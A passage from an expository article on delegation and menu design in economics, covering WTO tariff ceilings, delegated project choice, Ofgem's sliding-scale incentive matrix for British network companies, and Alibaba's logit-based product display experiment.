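Anesi and Seidmann also find that the leader may prefer a follower who knows less. In the standard example, suppose the follower learns only whether θ is above or below 0.5, and the menu consists of 0.26 and 0.76. A follower who knows that θ is below 0.5 would ideally take 0.5, so it chooses 0.26, which is slightly closer than 0.76. A follower who knows that θ is above 0.5 chooses 0.76. The leader's expected loss is about 0.021, half its loss with a fully informed follower and the best ceiling. The leader does better because the actions a less informed follower might want are farther apart, so the menu can lead the follower to choose differently in each case.

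If the follower has to spend effort to learn the state, the leader has a different reason to leave a gap in the menu. Ball and Gao show that when the bias is small, the best menu has a ceiling and a gap around the action that an uninformed follower would choose. The gap makes staying uninformed worse for the follower, who therefore works harder to learn the state. For some costs of effort, the leader even prefers a slightly biased follower to an unbiased one, because the gap then removes an action that the leader did not much want.

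*Generalized Delegation* (Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo, 2025) gives conditions under which the best menu consists of separate points, or of both points and intervals. Real menus of separate points include the fixed shifts hospitals offer volunteers and the donation amounts charities suggest.

No interval helps if the follower wants the same thing in every state. Hu and Lei (2022), in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*, describe a political adviser who always gets 2 from an aggressive policy, 1 from a mild one and 0 from no change. The policymaker gets 1 from the policy that suits the circumstances, −3 from the other one and 0 from no change. Each new policy is equally likely to be suitable, and only the adviser knows which one is. If the policymaker allows both, the adviser always picks the aggressive one, and the policymaker averages −1. The policymaker can instead promise to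 accept a mild proposal for certain and an aggressive one with probability one half. The adviser then expects 1 from either proposal and loses nothing by being honest. If the adviser is honest, the policymaker averages 0.75.

Randomising does not help the leader in Holmström's standard example, but *Delegation without Priors* (2026) finds that in a different setting a leader can do best by drawing the menu at random. Every menu the leader might draw contains the same default action, and some also contain an interval from which the follower may choose.

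### Why WTO members agree on maximum tariffs

In Amador and Bagwell's model, two governments negotiate before either knows how much pressure it will face. Together they are the leader, and they want to maximize the sum of their payoffs. The follower is the importing government at a later date, after it has privately learned how much weight it gives to the profits of domestic firms that compete with imports. It prefers a higher tariff than would be best for both countries together because it ignores the harm to foreign exporters.

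In their example with linear supply and demand, a tariff of 1/6 stops all trade in the good. If the government's weight on domestic profits is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 (the same weight as other income) and 1.6, their formula gives a ceiling of about 0.094.

| Weight on domestic profits | Importer's favourite tariff | Best tariff for both countries | Tariff charged under the ceiling |
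|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.050 |
| 1.15 | 0.071 | 0.029 | 0.071 |
| 1.30 | 0.094 | 0.061 | 0.094 |
| 1.45 | 0.117 | 0.094 | 0.094 |
| 1.60 | 0.141 | 0.129 | 0.094 |

Half the time here, the government is under little pressure and charges less than the ceiling allows. When the ceiling binds, the weight averages 1.45, and the ceiling is the tariff that is best for both countries at that weight. The ceiling rises with the largest possible weight. If that weight were 1.75, the ceiling would be 1/6, so the best agreement would not restrict the importer at all.

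Amador and Bagwell prove that a ceiling is best if the harm to the exporting country depends only on the tariff, high weights are at least as likely as low ones, the importer's payoff is never more than twice as sharply curved as the joint payoff, and the best ceiling binds in some states but not all. Under these conditions, the countries cannot gain by allowing higher tariffs after costly paperwork. A ceiling also remains best when governments can pay each other, provided enough of each payment is lost. In the straight-line example with equally likely weights, this holds as long as no more than a third of any payment reaches the other country. If very little is lost, governments can do better than a ceiling.

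Trade economists call the gap between the bound rate and the rate a government actually charges "binding overhang". Amador and Bagwell quote a 2009 WTO report that found it in most members' commitments. They also cite Bouët and Laborde's (2010) estimate that world trade would fall by 9.9 per cent if the major economies raised their tariffs to the bound rates. India's bound rates average about 50 per cent, but the rates it has charged in recent years average about 17 per cent. In the United States both averages were about 3.4 per cent before 2025.

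The model explains why overhang exists better than it explains its size. A government in the model sometimes raises its tariff to the ceiling, but it is hard to imagine the pressure that would make India triple its average tariff. Beshkar, Bond and Rho, whose work Amador and Bagwell describe, extended the straight-line model to countries of different sizes. They predicted higher ceilings and more frequent overhang for smaller countries, presumably because a small importer's tariffs do little harm abroad. They found support for this prediction in the data. But a rival theory by Horn, Maggi and Staiger also predicts overhang, because detailed agreements are costly to write.

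### Governments that ignore their ceilings

All of this assumes the follower cannot choose an action outside the menu. In April 2025 the United States announced extra tariffs of at least 10 per cent on goods from nearly every country, about three times its average bound rate. Its extra tariffs on Chinese goods soon reached 145 per cent, and China responded with 125 per cent on American goods. Both governments cut their tariffs in May. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court held that the emergency-powers law used to impose these tariffs did not authorise them. But the court was enforcing limits Congress had set for the president and did not rule on the ceilings the United States had promised other countries.

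In *Delegation Theory and the Delegation of Tariff-Negotiation Authority*, Bagwell and Amador (2019) apply the same theory to the power to negotiate tariffs, which Congress has lent to presidents since 1934. They again find general conditions under which a cap is best. This cap is easier to enforce because American courts can strike down a president's actions and the government generally obeys their rulings.

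The WTO has much weaker means of enforcement. A country that wins a case can get permission to raise tariffs against the offender. But since December 2019 the WTO's appeals body has had too few members to hear cases, because the United States blocked new appointments. A government that loses a case can therefore appeal and leave the ruling unresolved. In the three-phase form, a ceiling is a response rule with no penalty up to the limit and retaliation above it. If the retaliation is uncertain or mild, the menu still includes rates above the ceiling, but they carry an expected penalty.

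A leader that expects a follower might refuse its menu should offer a more generous one. Augias and Uhe (2025), in *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals*, study followers who can choose from options of their own instead. They show that, in a common version of the model with constant bias, the leader allows more when the follower's outside options are better. By this logic, a country that can withstand a trade war should have a higher tariff ceiling than one that cannot. But the United States had some of the lowest ceilings in the WTO, and it stayed within them while its governments wanted low tariffs anyway.

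### Choosing among projects

Often the options do not lie on a scale. Suppose a firm asks a recruitment agency to find a candidate. The agency sees several candidates and proposes the one it likes best, and the firm can examine only that one. The firm can announce what kind of candidate it will accept, but it cannot list the acceptable candidates by name. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2025) traces this version to Armstrong and Vickers (2010), whose follower has several possible projects, each with one value for the leader and another for the follower.

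Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018) asked how much the leader loses by not seeing all the projects. They proved that if the projects' values are independent, the leader can secure at least half of what it would get by seeing everything and choosing for itself. It only has to announce a threshold and accept any project worth at least that much to it.

To prove this, let M be the value of the best project to the leader, and choose the threshold t so that there is an even chance that at least one project reaches it. Half the time the leader gets a project worth at least t, which contributes t/2 to its average. It also gets any excess of the proposed project's value over t. If only one project reaches t, the follower has to propose that one, and for any given project the chance that no other reaches t is at least one half. The leader's average excess is therefore at least half the sum of all the projects'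 average excesses, and so at least half the average excess of the best project. The leader thus averages at least half of t + E[max(M − t, 0)], which is at least half of E[M]. The proof's only assumption about the follower's tastes is that it prefers any project to none.

In general, no announcement can guarantee the leader more than half of what it would average if it saw the projects' values. Suppose one project is certain to be worth 1 to the leader, and another is worth 100 with a probability of 1 per cent and otherwise nothing. A leader who saw both values would average 1.99. If the follower prefers the certain project, the leader averages 1, whether it accepts both projects or only the risky one when it is worth 100.

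The leader does better in typical cases. Suppose there are two projects, and each is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1 to the leader. A fully informed leader would average 0.67. If the follower's ranking is the exact opposite of the leader's and the leader accepts everything, the leader gets the worse project and averages 0.33. Accepting only projects worth at least about 0.41, the best threshold, raises this average to 0.55. When all the projects' values come from the same distribution, Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that the leader can get at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the fully informed value, for any number of projects.

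These guarantees depend on the leader being able to check what a proposed project is worth. Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart (2024) study leaders who can only allow or forbid each project in advance. According to Hajiaghayi and Shin, such a leader cannot guarantee any fixed share of the fully informed value. It can secure a third of what the best list of allowed projects would give, and finding the best list is NP-hard. Work from 2025 covers leaders who can pay to inspect projects and leaders with several followers. Bechtel and Dughmi show that when many followers have similar sets of projects, the leader gets almost all of the fully informed value, because the followers compete to have their proposals accepted.

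Search costs can also remove the guarantee. In *Delegated Pandora's Box* (Bechtel, Dughmi and Patel, 2022), the follower must pay to discover each project's value, and the leader bears costs too. If each project has only two possible values, the leader can still secure a fixed share of what it would get if it did the search itself. With more possible values, that share may be close to zero. The leader can again secure a fixed share if it can decide in advance how to divide the cost of examining each project. For example, a firm might pay for most interviews with promising candidates and leave the rest to the agency.

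A leader who does not know what projects exist can learn by changing the threshold over time. *Regret Analysis of Repeated Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2024) describes a customer who regularly hires workers through an online platform. The platform prefers workers who finish quickly, even if they are not very good, and the customer can insist on certain certificates. If the values of the projects are fixed and the platform considers only the current job, the customer's total loss over T jobs is at most of the order of log log T, which barely grows as T increases. A platform that values future jobs as much as the current one can hide good workers until the customer lowers the standard, giving up a little now for a better menu later, as the chooser who lies to the cake cutter does. No strategy then guarantees that the customer's average loss per job will approach zero.

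## Spending plans of British electricity networks: a menu of contracts

Ofgem, the regulator of Britain's gas and electricity networks, can use payments to encourage good choices, whereas WTO members can limit each other's tariffs but usually cannot pay each other. The companies that own the local electricity wires are monopolies, and every few years Ofgem decides how much each may collect from customers. A company profits if Ofgem overestimates how much the company needs to spend, and the company knows its own costs much better than Ofgem does.

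In the review for 2005 to 2010, the fourteen distribution companies together asked for about 50 per cent more investment than they had been making. Ofgem's engineering consultants, PB Power, estimated what each company needed, but Ofgem did not want to rely entirely on their judgement. An estimate that was too low might leave a network short of investment, and one that was too high would give the company a windfall. Ofgem's *Electricity Distribution Price Control Review* (2004) therefore offered the companies a menu called the sliding scale. A company could choose a low allowance and keep a large share of anything it saved, or a high allowance and keep a small share.

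### The matrix of 2004

Each company chose a contract by submitting a forecast of its capital spending. The ratio of this forecast to the consultants' estimate determined the company's allowance, its share and a fixed payment. A company that spent less than its allowance kept its share of the difference, and one that spent more bore the same share of the excess. These are some columns of the published matrix, in £ million, for a company whose needs the consultants put at £100 million.

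| | Forecast 100 | Forecast 110 | Forecast 120 | Forecast 130 | Forecast 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowance | 105 | 107.5 | 110 | 112.5 | 115 |
| Company's share | 40% | 35% | 30% | 25% | 20% |
| Fixed payment | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.6 | −0.8 | −2.4 |
| Reward if it spends 100 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Reward if it spends 110 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.1 | −1.4 |
| Reward if it spends 120 | −3.5 | −2.7 | −2.4 | −2.6 | −3.4 |
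| Reward if it spends 130 | −7.5 | −6.2 | −5.4 | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Reward if it spends 140 | −11.5 | −9.7 | −8.4 | −7.6 | −7.4 |

The reward comes on top of the normal return on capital. A company that forecasts 100 and spends 100 gets the fixed payment of 2.5 plus 40 per cent of the 5 it has saved, a total of 4.5. If it had forecast 120, its allowance would have been larger but its reward only 3.6.

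In every row, the largest reward is in the column where the forecast equals the spending. A company that knows it must spend 120 loses money whatever it forecasts, but it loses least by forecasting 120. In every column, the reward rises as spending falls, so the company still has a reason to economise after making its forecast.

### Why an accurate forecast pays best

Let x be the forecast and c the actual cost. The column for x has a fixed payment K(x), a share s(x) and an allowance A(x), so the company's reward is

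K(x) + s(x)(A(x) − c).

The derivative of the reward with respect to the forecast is K′ + s′·(A − c) + s·A′. For an accurate forecast to be best, this must be zero at x = c, whatever c is. The regulator must therefore choose K so that, for every x,

K′ + s′·(A − x) + s·A′ = 0.

Subtracting this from the derivative leaves s′(x)(x − c). The share falls as the forecast rises, so s′ is negative. The reward therefore rises with the forecast when x is below c and falls when x is above c, so the best forecast is x = c.

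In the 2004 matrix, each extra point on the forecast lowers the share by 0.5 percentage points and raises the allowance by 0.25. The condition then gives K(x) = 2.5 − 0.075(x − 100) − 0.00125(x − 100)², which matches the published payments to within about 0.1. A company that forecasts x and spends c loses 0.0025(x − c)² compared with an accurate forecast, so an error of 10 costs it 0.25 and an error of 20 costs it 1.

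Because each column is a straight line in c, a company that is unsure of its costs and cares only about its average reward should forecast its average cost. The size of the allowance does not affect the incentive to be honest. In later reviews Ofgem set the allowance by giving its own estimate a weight of 75 per cent and the company's forecast a weight of 25 per cent, so a higher forecast raised the allowance, but the fixed payment offset this exactly. Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018), a set of workshop slides, presents two matrices with identical rewards, one with this rule and one with an allowance of 100 for everybody. With the rule, a company that forecasts 120 gets an allowance of 105 and pays 0.25. Without it, the company gets an allowance of 100 and receives 2. Its share is 45 per cent either way, so the extra allowance of 5 is worth 2.25, the difference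 between the two payments.

### Why low-cost companies keep a profit

The matrix gives the largest share and the largest reward to the companies that need to spend least. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole developed the theory behind this pattern in the 1980s, and a case with two types of company is enough to explain it.

Suppose a company's costs before any effort to cut them are equally likely to be 100 or 110, and only the company knows which. Cutting costs by e takes effort that its managers consider equivalent to losing e²/40. A company that keeps everything it saves will cut costs by 20, with effort equivalent to a loss of 10. A company that keeps half will cut costs by 10, with effort equivalent to a loss of 2.5.

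If the regulator knew the company's costs, it would offer a low-cost company a fixed price of 90 and a high-cost company a fixed price of 100. Each would just cover its spending and trouble, and customers would pay 95 on average. If the regulator offers both prices to a company it cannot identify, every company takes 100. The regulator does better with these two contracts:

- a fixed price of 95;
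- a refund of whatever the company spends, plus half the amount by which its spending is below 105.

A high-cost company would lose 5 on the fixed price, so it takes the refund contract, spends 100 and receives 102.5, which just covers its spending and trouble. A low-cost company takes the fixed price, spends 80 and is left with 5 after its trouble. It could also make 5 by taking the refund contract and spending 90, so it gains nothing by pretending to have high costs. Customers pay 98.75 on average, compared with about 99.4 under the best single contract.

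The low-cost company's 5 is an information rent, profit it keeps because the regulator cannot tell it apart from a high-cost one. The regulator can reduce this rent by making the refund contract less attractive. If a high-cost company kept only 40 per cent of its savings, the rent would fall to 4. But the high-cost company would then make less effort to save, and in this example the loss from that outweighs the gain from the lower rent once the share is below half. So the low-cost company gets the full incentive and a rent, while the high-cost company gets a weaker incentive and no rent. Sellers design price menus in the same way. They give the keenest buyers a discount on the large package, and make the small package smaller than other buyers would happily pay for, so that the keenest buyers do not choose it.

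### What the companies forecast and what they spent

In 2004 the companies chose different contracts from the menu. Western Power Distribution's two companies forecast exactly what the consultants had estimated, so they got a share of 40 per cent and allowances about 5 per cent above their own forecasts. EDF's three companies together forecast 22 per cent more than the consultants and got a share of 29 per cent. Its London company asked for £536 million, the consultants thought it needed £398 million, and its allowance was £452 million. Ofgem calculated the share for each ownership group as a whole, because an owner of several companies could otherwise have gained by moving costs between them.

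Ofgem was encouraged that some of the companies furthest above the consultants' estimates reconsidered their forecasts during the review. This is weak evidence that the menu worked. Ofgem had agreed to requests from EDF and SP to leave certain items out of the comparison. That brought their forecasts closer to the estimates and raised their shares, but it does not show that they planned to spend less.

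Ofgem later applied the menu to companies' total spending and called it the Information Quality Incentive. It used this version in the price controls that began in 2013 for gas networks and electricity transmission, and in 2015 for electricity distribution. In *RIIO-ED1*, its decision for the 2015 round, Ofgem settled early with Western Power Distribution because of the quality of the company's plan. The other five groups forecast spending 4 to 13 per cent more than Ofgem thought efficient.

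By 2018 Ofgem could compare the companies' forecasts with what they expected to have spent by the end of each price control. The forecasts were systematically higher, and the gaps in Ofgem's chart range from 1 to 23 per cent. Ofgem acknowledged that some of the difference may be genuine savings. If the prices of materials and labour rose more slowly than everyone expected, that would also have pushed all the companies' spending below their forecasts. But the menu was supposed to make each forecast as likely to be too low as too high, and most of the errors favoured the companies.

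The penalty for exaggerating was also very small. Under the matrix for gas distribution, a company that forecast £105 million and spent £85 million received £12.1 million. If it had forecast accurately, it would have received £12.4 million.

### Forecasts that move the benchmark

The proof that a company does best by forecasting honestly assumes that the regulator's own estimate does not depend on what the company says. According to the consultation version of Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology* (2019), this was not true in practice. Much of what Ofgem knew about costs came from the companies, and in the 2015 round it began its estimates by comparing their forecasts. A company that expected to influence the estimate could gain more by raising it than it lost by forecasting inaccurately.

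A company gains by exaggerating its forecast if it has even slight influence on the consultants' estimate. Suppose a company under the 2004 matrix will spend 100, and the consultants would estimate 100 if it forecast honestly but raise their estimate by 10p for each extra £1 in its forecast. The company then does best to forecast about 109. The inaccurate forecast costs it about 0.2, but the higher estimate is worth about 0.4. A small exaggeration costs almost nothing because the loss grows with the square of the error, while each extra £1 on the estimate is worth about 45p.

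This seems to me the most serious objection, because a better matrix cannot remove it. Ofgem considered an "intensified" version with larger penalties but concluded that it would not solve the underlying problem. Even under that version, a company that forecast 15 per cent too much would have lost only about 1 per cent of its total spending.

Ofgem also doubted that companies care only about their average reward. Suppose a company's costs are equally likely to be 90 or 110. If it forecasts 100, its reward varies by 8 between the two cases. If it forecasts 120, its reward varies by only 6, but is 1 lower on average. A cautious company might accept that and forecast too high, even if its forecast had no influence on the benchmark.

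### Complicated menus and bad choices

Ofgem thought the scheme was complex and hard to explain inside a company. It had seen no evidence that companies paid their staff for accurate forecasts, so the people who prepared the plans may have had little reason to care about the matrix. The final version of Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology* (2019) reports that one network company thought the scheme had produced better outcomes than no incentive at all, while another thought it had not sufficiently rewarded efficient plans. Some respondents said the scheme would have influenced behaviour more if Ofgem had shared the design earlier, which is plausible because companies can respond to a menu only once they have seen it.

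A simpler menu might have achieved most of the benefit. In *Simple Menus of Contracts in Cost-Based Procurement and Regulation* (2003), William Rogerson proved that, under standard assumptions about costs and effort, the best menu with only two items, a fixed price and a full refund of costs, achieves at least three-quarters of the gain from the best menu of any length. In the example above, customers would pay 100 on average if companies chose between a fixed price of 90 and a full refund, compared with 105 if every company were refunded and 98.75 under the best menu. The two-item menu therefore achieves 80 per cent of the possible saving.

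Followers can also choose badly from a menu even when the right choice should be obvious. Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor (2017), in *Choose to Lose*, studied the health plans that 23,894 employees of an American firm chose from a long menu. The plans differed only in their price and in how much of the medical bills the employee had to pay. Nearly every plan with a low deductible, the amount a patient pays before the insurance contributes, was worse than an otherwise identical plan with a high one. For example, an employee who pays $500 a year more for a deductible that is $250 lower ends up at least $250 worse off, however ill or healthy they are.

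Most employees chose plans that were worse in this way, which cost them the equivalent of 24 per cent of their premiums. Employees with low incomes made this mistake more often. Follow-up experiments suggested that the length of the menu was not the main reason, and that many people did not understand how insurance works. A leader therefore cannot assume that options designed for nobody are harmless, as they would be if every follower picked a best reply.

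An electricity company can hire economists to read the matrix, so it should make fewer such mistakes than an employee choosing a health plan. But it has less reason to avoid them, because a forecast that is 10 per cent too high costs it only a quarter of 1 per cent of its spending.

### What replaced the menu

Ofgem dropped the menu for gas networks and electricity transmission from 2021. Ofgem (2019) made the same decision for electricity distribution from 2023, because it had seen no evidence that its reasoning did not apply there.

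The company's share now depends on how well Ofgem can check its costs against independent evidence, such as past spending or competitive tenders. The 2019 plan set the share at 50 per cent for costs that Ofgem could check with high confidence and 15 per cent for other costs, so a company with half its spending in each category would keep 32.5 per cent of its savings. The share is lower for costs that Ofgem cannot check because underspending on them may be due to efficiency or to an allowance that was too generous, so Ofgem returns more of the money to customers. Two network companies objected that this makes the incentive weakest for uncertain costs, where managers can save most.

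Ofgem separately rewards or penalises a company for its business plan, by up to 2 per cent of the allowance under the 2019 design. It also fines the company 10 per cent of any costs that Ofgem removes from the plan as poorly justified. Ofgem thus relies on auditing the company's forecast, and the company no longer selects a contract through that forecast.

Companies still request more than Ofgem allows. *RIIO-ED2 Final Determinations*, by the consultancy Oxera, covers the first electricity distribution control without the menu and reports that Ofgem allowed 11.8 per cent less than the companies requested. Their requests were therefore about 13 per cent above the allowances, whereas in 2004 the forecasts were 11 per cent above the consultants' estimates. For gas networks and electricity transmission, Oxera's *RIIO-3 Final Determinations* reports that in December 2025 Ofgem allowed 85 per cent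 of what the companies requested. These gaps depend on both the regulator's strictness and the companies' exaggeration, so they do not show whether the menu restrained the companies, but they give no sign that forecasts became more accurate without it.

### Today's choice and tomorrow's menu

Ofgem resets allowances every few years, so a company that reveals low costs may get a smaller allowance next time. In 2004 Ofgem warned that spending would be "important evidence at the next review". The warning was reasonable, since customers should not have to pay twice for work a company had postponed, but it also gave companies a reason to hide savings.

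The example with two types shows how strong this reason can be. Suppose there are two reviews, and at the second the regulator offers each company the lowest fixed price it believes the company will accept. A low-cost company that takes the price of 95 at the first review earns 5, then earns nothing after the second, when the regulator offers it 90. If it instead takes the refund contract and lets its spending rise to 100, it looks like a high-cost company. It earns only 2.5 after the first review, but the regulator offers it 100 at the second and it earns 10, so it is better off wasting money for the several years between reviews.

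The regulator would have to raise the first fixed price to 102.5 to persuade the low-cost company to be honest. A high-cost company would then take that price as well, earn 2.5 and refuse the next offer. Economists call this problem the ratchet effect. It arises because the regulator cannot commit to its future offers. If it could promise to offer the original menu twice, the low-cost company would have no reason to pretend that its costs were high.

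Ofgem's commitment was also incomplete within a single review. Before the 2015 round, it told companies that if their forecasts matched its estimates of efficient costs, they would earn only their normal return. After the companies submitted their plans, Ofgem reduced its estimates to allow for lower price rises and savings from smarter grids. None of the companies still under review then qualified for a reward. Ofgem then raised the fixed payments so that a company could forecast 2.9 per cent more than the estimate and still earn its normal return. The change cost customers about £290 million.

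An energy supplier appealed, arguing that the change could not improve plans already submitted and that companies would expect similar leniency in future. Ofgem replied that companies would stop trusting a scheme that rewarded none of them. The competition authority hearing the appeal accepted that Ofgem was entitled to avoid this outcome. Both arguments concern the next review, because raising every fixed payment by the same amount does not change which forecast is best for each company to submit.

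### Menus that identify a follower

A menu can reveal a follower's type much faster than a series of single offers. Suppose a seller wants to know how much a buyer values an item, up to £100. If the seller offers one price per round and halves the range each time, as the cake cutter did, it needs about seven rounds to distinguish a hundred values. It could instead offer a menu in which any chance x of receiving the item costs 50x² pounds. A buyer who values the item at v expects to gain vx − 50x², and does best with x = v/100. A buyer who picks a 30 per cent chance, for £4.50, must therefore value the item at £30. Ofgem's matrix works the same way, because companies with different expected costs prefer different columns.

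*Learning in Online Principal-Agent Interactions* (Han, Albert and Xu, 2023) shows that a menu can reveal the follower's type in a much wider class of games, including some without payments. Suppose the leader can adjust its strategy in at least two directions, as police can when they divide patrols among three sites. The leader finds a strategy around which small changes would not alter any type's reply, then lets the follower choose from all strategies within a small distance of it. Each type picks the point on the edge that lies furthest in the direction it likes. If no two types like the same direction, the choice identifies the type in one round. But if the leader has only two actions, its strategy is a single probability, and every type picks either the highest or the lowest on offer, so the menu cannot tell more than two types apart.

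Such a menu has the same weakness as Ofgem's. Its options are close together, so a follower loses little by choosing another type's option, and it may gain a lot if the leader would otherwise use its choice against it later. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (Albert, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) studies followers who think ahead in this way and leaders who can commit to a plan for all rounds. If a seller repeatedly offers the same item to a patient buyer whose valuation is fixed, no such plan earns more than offering the best single-round price every time. Baron and Besanko had earlier found that a regulator dealing with a firm over two periods can do no better than repeat the one-period scheme if the firm's type does not change.

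Albert and colleagues show that this result is unusual. In games with randomly drawn payoffs, the probability that the leader can gain by learning approaches one as the number of possible types grows. Presumably this is because all buyers want a lower price, while followers in a random game prefer different moves by the leader. The leader can then reward one type for revealing itself with something the other types do not want.

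Electricity companies are more like the buyers, because they all want a larger allowance. If their costs never changed, Ofgem's best policy in theory would be to promise to ignore what their forecasts reveal, which is the opposite of its warning in 2004. But their costs do change, and a regulator that ignored all past spending would soon be offering a menu based on outdated estimates.

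## Product displays at Alibaba: choosing which options to show

Ofgem could expect each electricity company to work out which column of the matrix suited it. An online shop with millions of customers cannot be sure what any one of them will buy, but it can estimate from past sales how likely a customer is to choose each product from a given display. The shop is the leader, its customers are the followers, and its menu is the set of products it shows. Random choice can make a longer menu worthwhile, as the first section explained, but a shop can still earn more by hiding some of its products.

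### The logit model

In the multinomial logit model, every product has a weight, a number that measures how much it appeals to customers, and buying nothing has a weight of 1. A customer picks a product with probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight of everything on display, including the 1 for buying nothing. If the display S contains products with weights vᵢ, the customer buys product i with probability

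vᵢ / (1 + Σ vⱼ),

where the sum runs over the products in S.

The formula assumes that each customer values a product at some average amount u plus a random term, and takes whichever option they value most. The random terms must be independent and follow a particular bell-shaped curve, the Gumbel distribution. Each product's weight is then e^u. The customer may know exactly what they want, so the randomness may only reflect what the shop cannot see. A shop with thousands of products can avoid estimating each u separately by treating u as a sum of contributions from features such as the price, the number of good reviews and the customer's past spending, and estimating how much each feature counts. Planners can use the same method to predict which schools families will choose, as in the next section.

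Suppose a shop has three products that earn it 10, 8 and 5, and each has a weight of 1.

| Display | Chance of selling each product | Chance of no sale | Expected revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5 |
| 10 and 8 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 6 |
| 10, 8 and 5 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5.75 |

The shop should hide the cheapest product. Showing it brings in some customers who would otherwise buy nothing, but it also leads others to switch from the products priced at 10 or 8.

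### Why the best display has a price cut-off

Let R be the expected revenue of a display and W its total weight, including the 1 for buying nothing. If the shop adds a product with price r and weight v, the new expected revenue is

(W × R + v × r) / (W + v).

This is a weighted average of R and r, so adding the product raises revenue exactly when its price is above R. Let R* be the revenue of the best display. If that display contained a product priced below R*, removing it would raise revenue, and if it left out a product priced above R*, adding it would raise revenue. So the best display consists of all the products priced above R*. (A product priced at exactly R* makes no difference.) In the example, R* is 6, which lies between 8 and 5.

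A shop with 20 products therefore has to compare only 20 displays instead of more than a million. Under this rule, a product's popularity is no reason to show it. If the product priced at 5 had a weight of 9 instead of 1, showing it would lower revenue from 6 to 5.25. But popularity does affect the cut-off. If customers were half as interested in all three products, showing the products priced at 10 and 8 would earn 4.5, and adding the one priced at 5 would raise this to 4.6.

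Talluri and van Ryzin proved the result for airlines in *Revenue Management Under a General Discrete Choice Model of Consumer Behavior* (2001). A seat sold cheaply today is not available to a business traveller tomorrow, so the airline subtracts the expected value of keeping the seat from every fare and then applies the same rule. In the example, if keeping a unit in stock is worth 7, the products earn 3, 1 and −2 after the subtraction, and the shop does best to show only the first.

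In their simulation of flights with 185 seats and ten fares, this method earned 12 per cent more than an adapted version of a common airline rule, although its planes were 74 per cent full, compared with 90 per cent under the rule. It closed the cheap fares so that passengers would buy more expensive ones. When passengers were more sensitive to price, the two methods earned about the same. The simulated passengers chose by the logit formula, which the method assumes, so the simulation presumably favoured it.

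### A limit on the number of products

The price cut-off can fail when the shop has room for only a few products, as on a shelf or phone screen. Suppose there is room for one. A product priced at 10 with a weight of 1 earns 5 on average, while a product priced at 8 with a weight of 3 earns 6. The shop should show the cheaper one, although it would show both if it had the space.

To find the best display, the shop can guess the best revenue and check the guess. A display earns at least z exactly when

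Σ vᵢ (rᵢ − z) ≥ z,

which is the revenue formula multiplied out. For a given z, the shop gives each product a score of vᵢ(rᵢ − z) and adds up the highest scores, as many as there are places. If the sum is more than z, the guess is too low, and if it is less, the guess is too high. In the example, a guess of 5 gives scores of 5 and 9. The best score, 9, is above 5, so the shop raises its guess. At 6 the scores are 4 and 6, and the best score equals the guess, so 6 is the highest possible revenue and the product priced at 8 is the right choice.

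Rusmevichientong, Shen and Shmoys (2010), in *Dynamic Assortment Optimization with a Multinomial Logit Choice Model and Capacity Constraint*, noticed that the shop needs to consider only a limited number of guesses. As z changes, each product's score moves along a straight line, so the ranking changes only where two lines cross. With 2,000 products there are at most about two million crossings, and a computer that halves the list at each step can find the right stretch between crossings in about 21 steps.

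### The experiment

Alibaba, a Chinese online retail company, runs the marketplaces Taobao and Tmall, where other firms sell. In 2018 a customer who clicked on a seller's discount coupon saw a page with six of that seller's products and could use the coupon on any of them. Sellers typically had between 100 and 2,000 products. Alibaba chose the six separately for each customer, within 50 milliseconds.

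Feldman, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Customer Choice Models versus Machine Learning*, compared two ways of choosing the six products. Alibaba's existing system used machine learning to estimate the chance that the customer would click on a product and the chance that a customer who clicked would buy it. It multiplied the two chances by the price and showed the six products with the highest results. Its estimates for a product did not depend on which other five were shown. The new system fitted a logit model to the previous week's visits and then solved the six-product problem described above.

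The experiment ran for a week in March 2018 and randomly divided about 5.6 million customers into three groups. The first group saw displays from the logit system, which used 25 features of products and customers. The second saw displays from the machine-learning system restricted to the same 25 features, and the third saw displays from Alibaba's full system, which used hundreds of features. Revenue is in renminbi (RMB), the Chinese currency.

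| | Logit, 25 features | Machine learning, 25 features | Machine learning, all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue per visit | 5.17 | 4.04 | 5.16 |
| Visits with a purchase | 2.39% | 1.96% | 2.49% |
| Average price of purchases | 216 | 206 | 207 |
| Buyers who took the product rated likeliest | 36% | 75% | 78% |

The logit system earned 28 per cent more than a machine-learning system limited to the same information. People usually quote this figure, but Alibaba was not using the limited system. The logit system only matched the full machine-learning system, and the 0.01 RMB difference between them could easily be chance. In September 2018, Feldman and colleagues ran a five-day test with about 2.2 million customers in which both systems used all the features, and the logit system earned 3.37 per cent more. That is a better estimate of what the method is worth to a company with good data.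 Alibaba adopted the logit system for most customers on these pages, and *Customer Choice Models vs. Machine Learning*, the published version of the article, puts the gain at 87 million RMB a year, or about $12 million.

### Why better predictions did not earn more

The machine-learning systems were much better at predicting which of the six products a buyer would take. The accuracy figures in the table are not strictly comparable, because each system predicted purchases from its own displays, and some displays make prediction easier, such as a page with one attractive product and five bad ones. But Feldman and colleagues also compared the two approaches on the same sales records from ten large sellers, and standard machine-learning software predicted better for all ten.

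They explain the result by substitution, meaning that a customer who does not see their favourite product may buy another. In the three-product example, each product sells with probability 1/4 when the shop shows all three. A system that ignores substitution treats these probabilities as fixed, so it would predict that hiding the cheapest product lowers revenue from 5.75 to 4.5. Revenue actually rises to 6, because two-thirds of the customers who would have bought the hidden product buy one of the others.

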